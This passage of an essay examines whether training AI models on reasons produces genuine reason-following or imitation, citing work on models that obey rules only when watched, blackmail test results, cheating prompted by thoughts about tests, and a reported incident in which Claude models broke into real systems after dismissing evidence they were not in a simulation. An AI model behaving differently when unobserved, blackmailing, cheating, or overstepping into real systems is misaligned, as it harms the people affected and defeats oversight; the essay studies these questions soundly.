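I don't think the maze results undermine the experiments on conduct, which compare one kind of reasoning with another. Extra computation can't explain why two copies of Llama with the same cheese examples came to favour different things, or why thoughts about tests led to cheating. The maze networks had also never seen any language, so the intermediate steps meant nothing to them beyond their place in the examples. A language model has read a great deal about honesty and cheating before fine-tuning, so reasoning about either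 can draw on what it already knows.

### Acting on reasons or imitating reasoning

A model that behaves better after training on reasons may be acting on them, or it may have learned to imitate a person who reasons well, which is the facsimile problem. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training can't favour acting on reasons over imitating someone who does. Kevin Baum also worked on the filter of ranked reasons, which puts the reasons outside the part of the agent that learns.

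The argument starts from the fact that training depends only on what a model does in recorded cases. One model might treat a rule as binding, and another might follow it only where someone would notice a violation. Both behave the same wherever anyone is checking, so training on the records can't favour the first. Showing a model the rule and its justification doesn't help, because what the model writes about them is also recorded behaviour, and both models would write the same things.

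This seems right about the records, but other things also help determine what a model learns. The cheese examples didn't favour affordability over America either, yet the documents tipped each model towards one of them. Baum and colleagues accept that such influences may affect which model training produces. They reply that nobody can check the result by watching the model, because what matters is how it acts when unobserved.

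Some evidence suggests that models can learn to talk about reasons before they act on them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits they had read about but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they were not just reciting it.

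A better test would change the facts a reason depends on. Suppose someone tells the two cheese models that Brie has become cheaper than cream cheese. A model that prefers cream cheese because it is affordable should switch to Brie, while one that prefers it because it is American should not. A model that had only learned to mention affordability might keep choosing cream cheese and calling it affordable. For the triage model, the engineers could add to a record that the patient's fingers were very cold, which can make the sensor read too low. A model that responds to the danger a low reading can signal, and not just to the number, should ask for another reading.

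The engineers would also need to train comparison models on explanations that were equally well written but belonged to other cases. If these models did as well, the improvement would more likely have come from good writing than from the reasons. The engineers could also examine the model's internals, for instance by suppressing whatever represents the harm to Kyle and checking whether the model became more likely to blackmail him.

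*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules match its behaviour. The model states a rule for handling a certain kind of request, and training adjusts the rule, the behaviour or both to make them agree. Agreement also improved on kinds of request left out of training. This would make a model's account of itself more useful, but a rule can describe behaviour accurately without producing it, as Kepler's laws describe a planet's motion. Showing that the rule guides the model would require changing the rule alone and checking whether the behaviour followed.

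Good results on tests like these would not show how a model behaves when it misjudges its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests and others like them.

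A model may have excellent reasons for not attacking a real company and still attack one because it believes the target isn't real, so the incidents don't show that those methods failed. But a person who cares about not harming anyone tries to find out whether the target is real. The models' readiness to dismiss the evidence resembles the excuse about the small weapon, except that they explained away a fact instead of a rule. A nurse could do the same by telling herself that a low reading must come from a faulty sensor. To catch this in a model, testers would have to vary both the strength of the temptation and the strength of the evidence that the situation is real.
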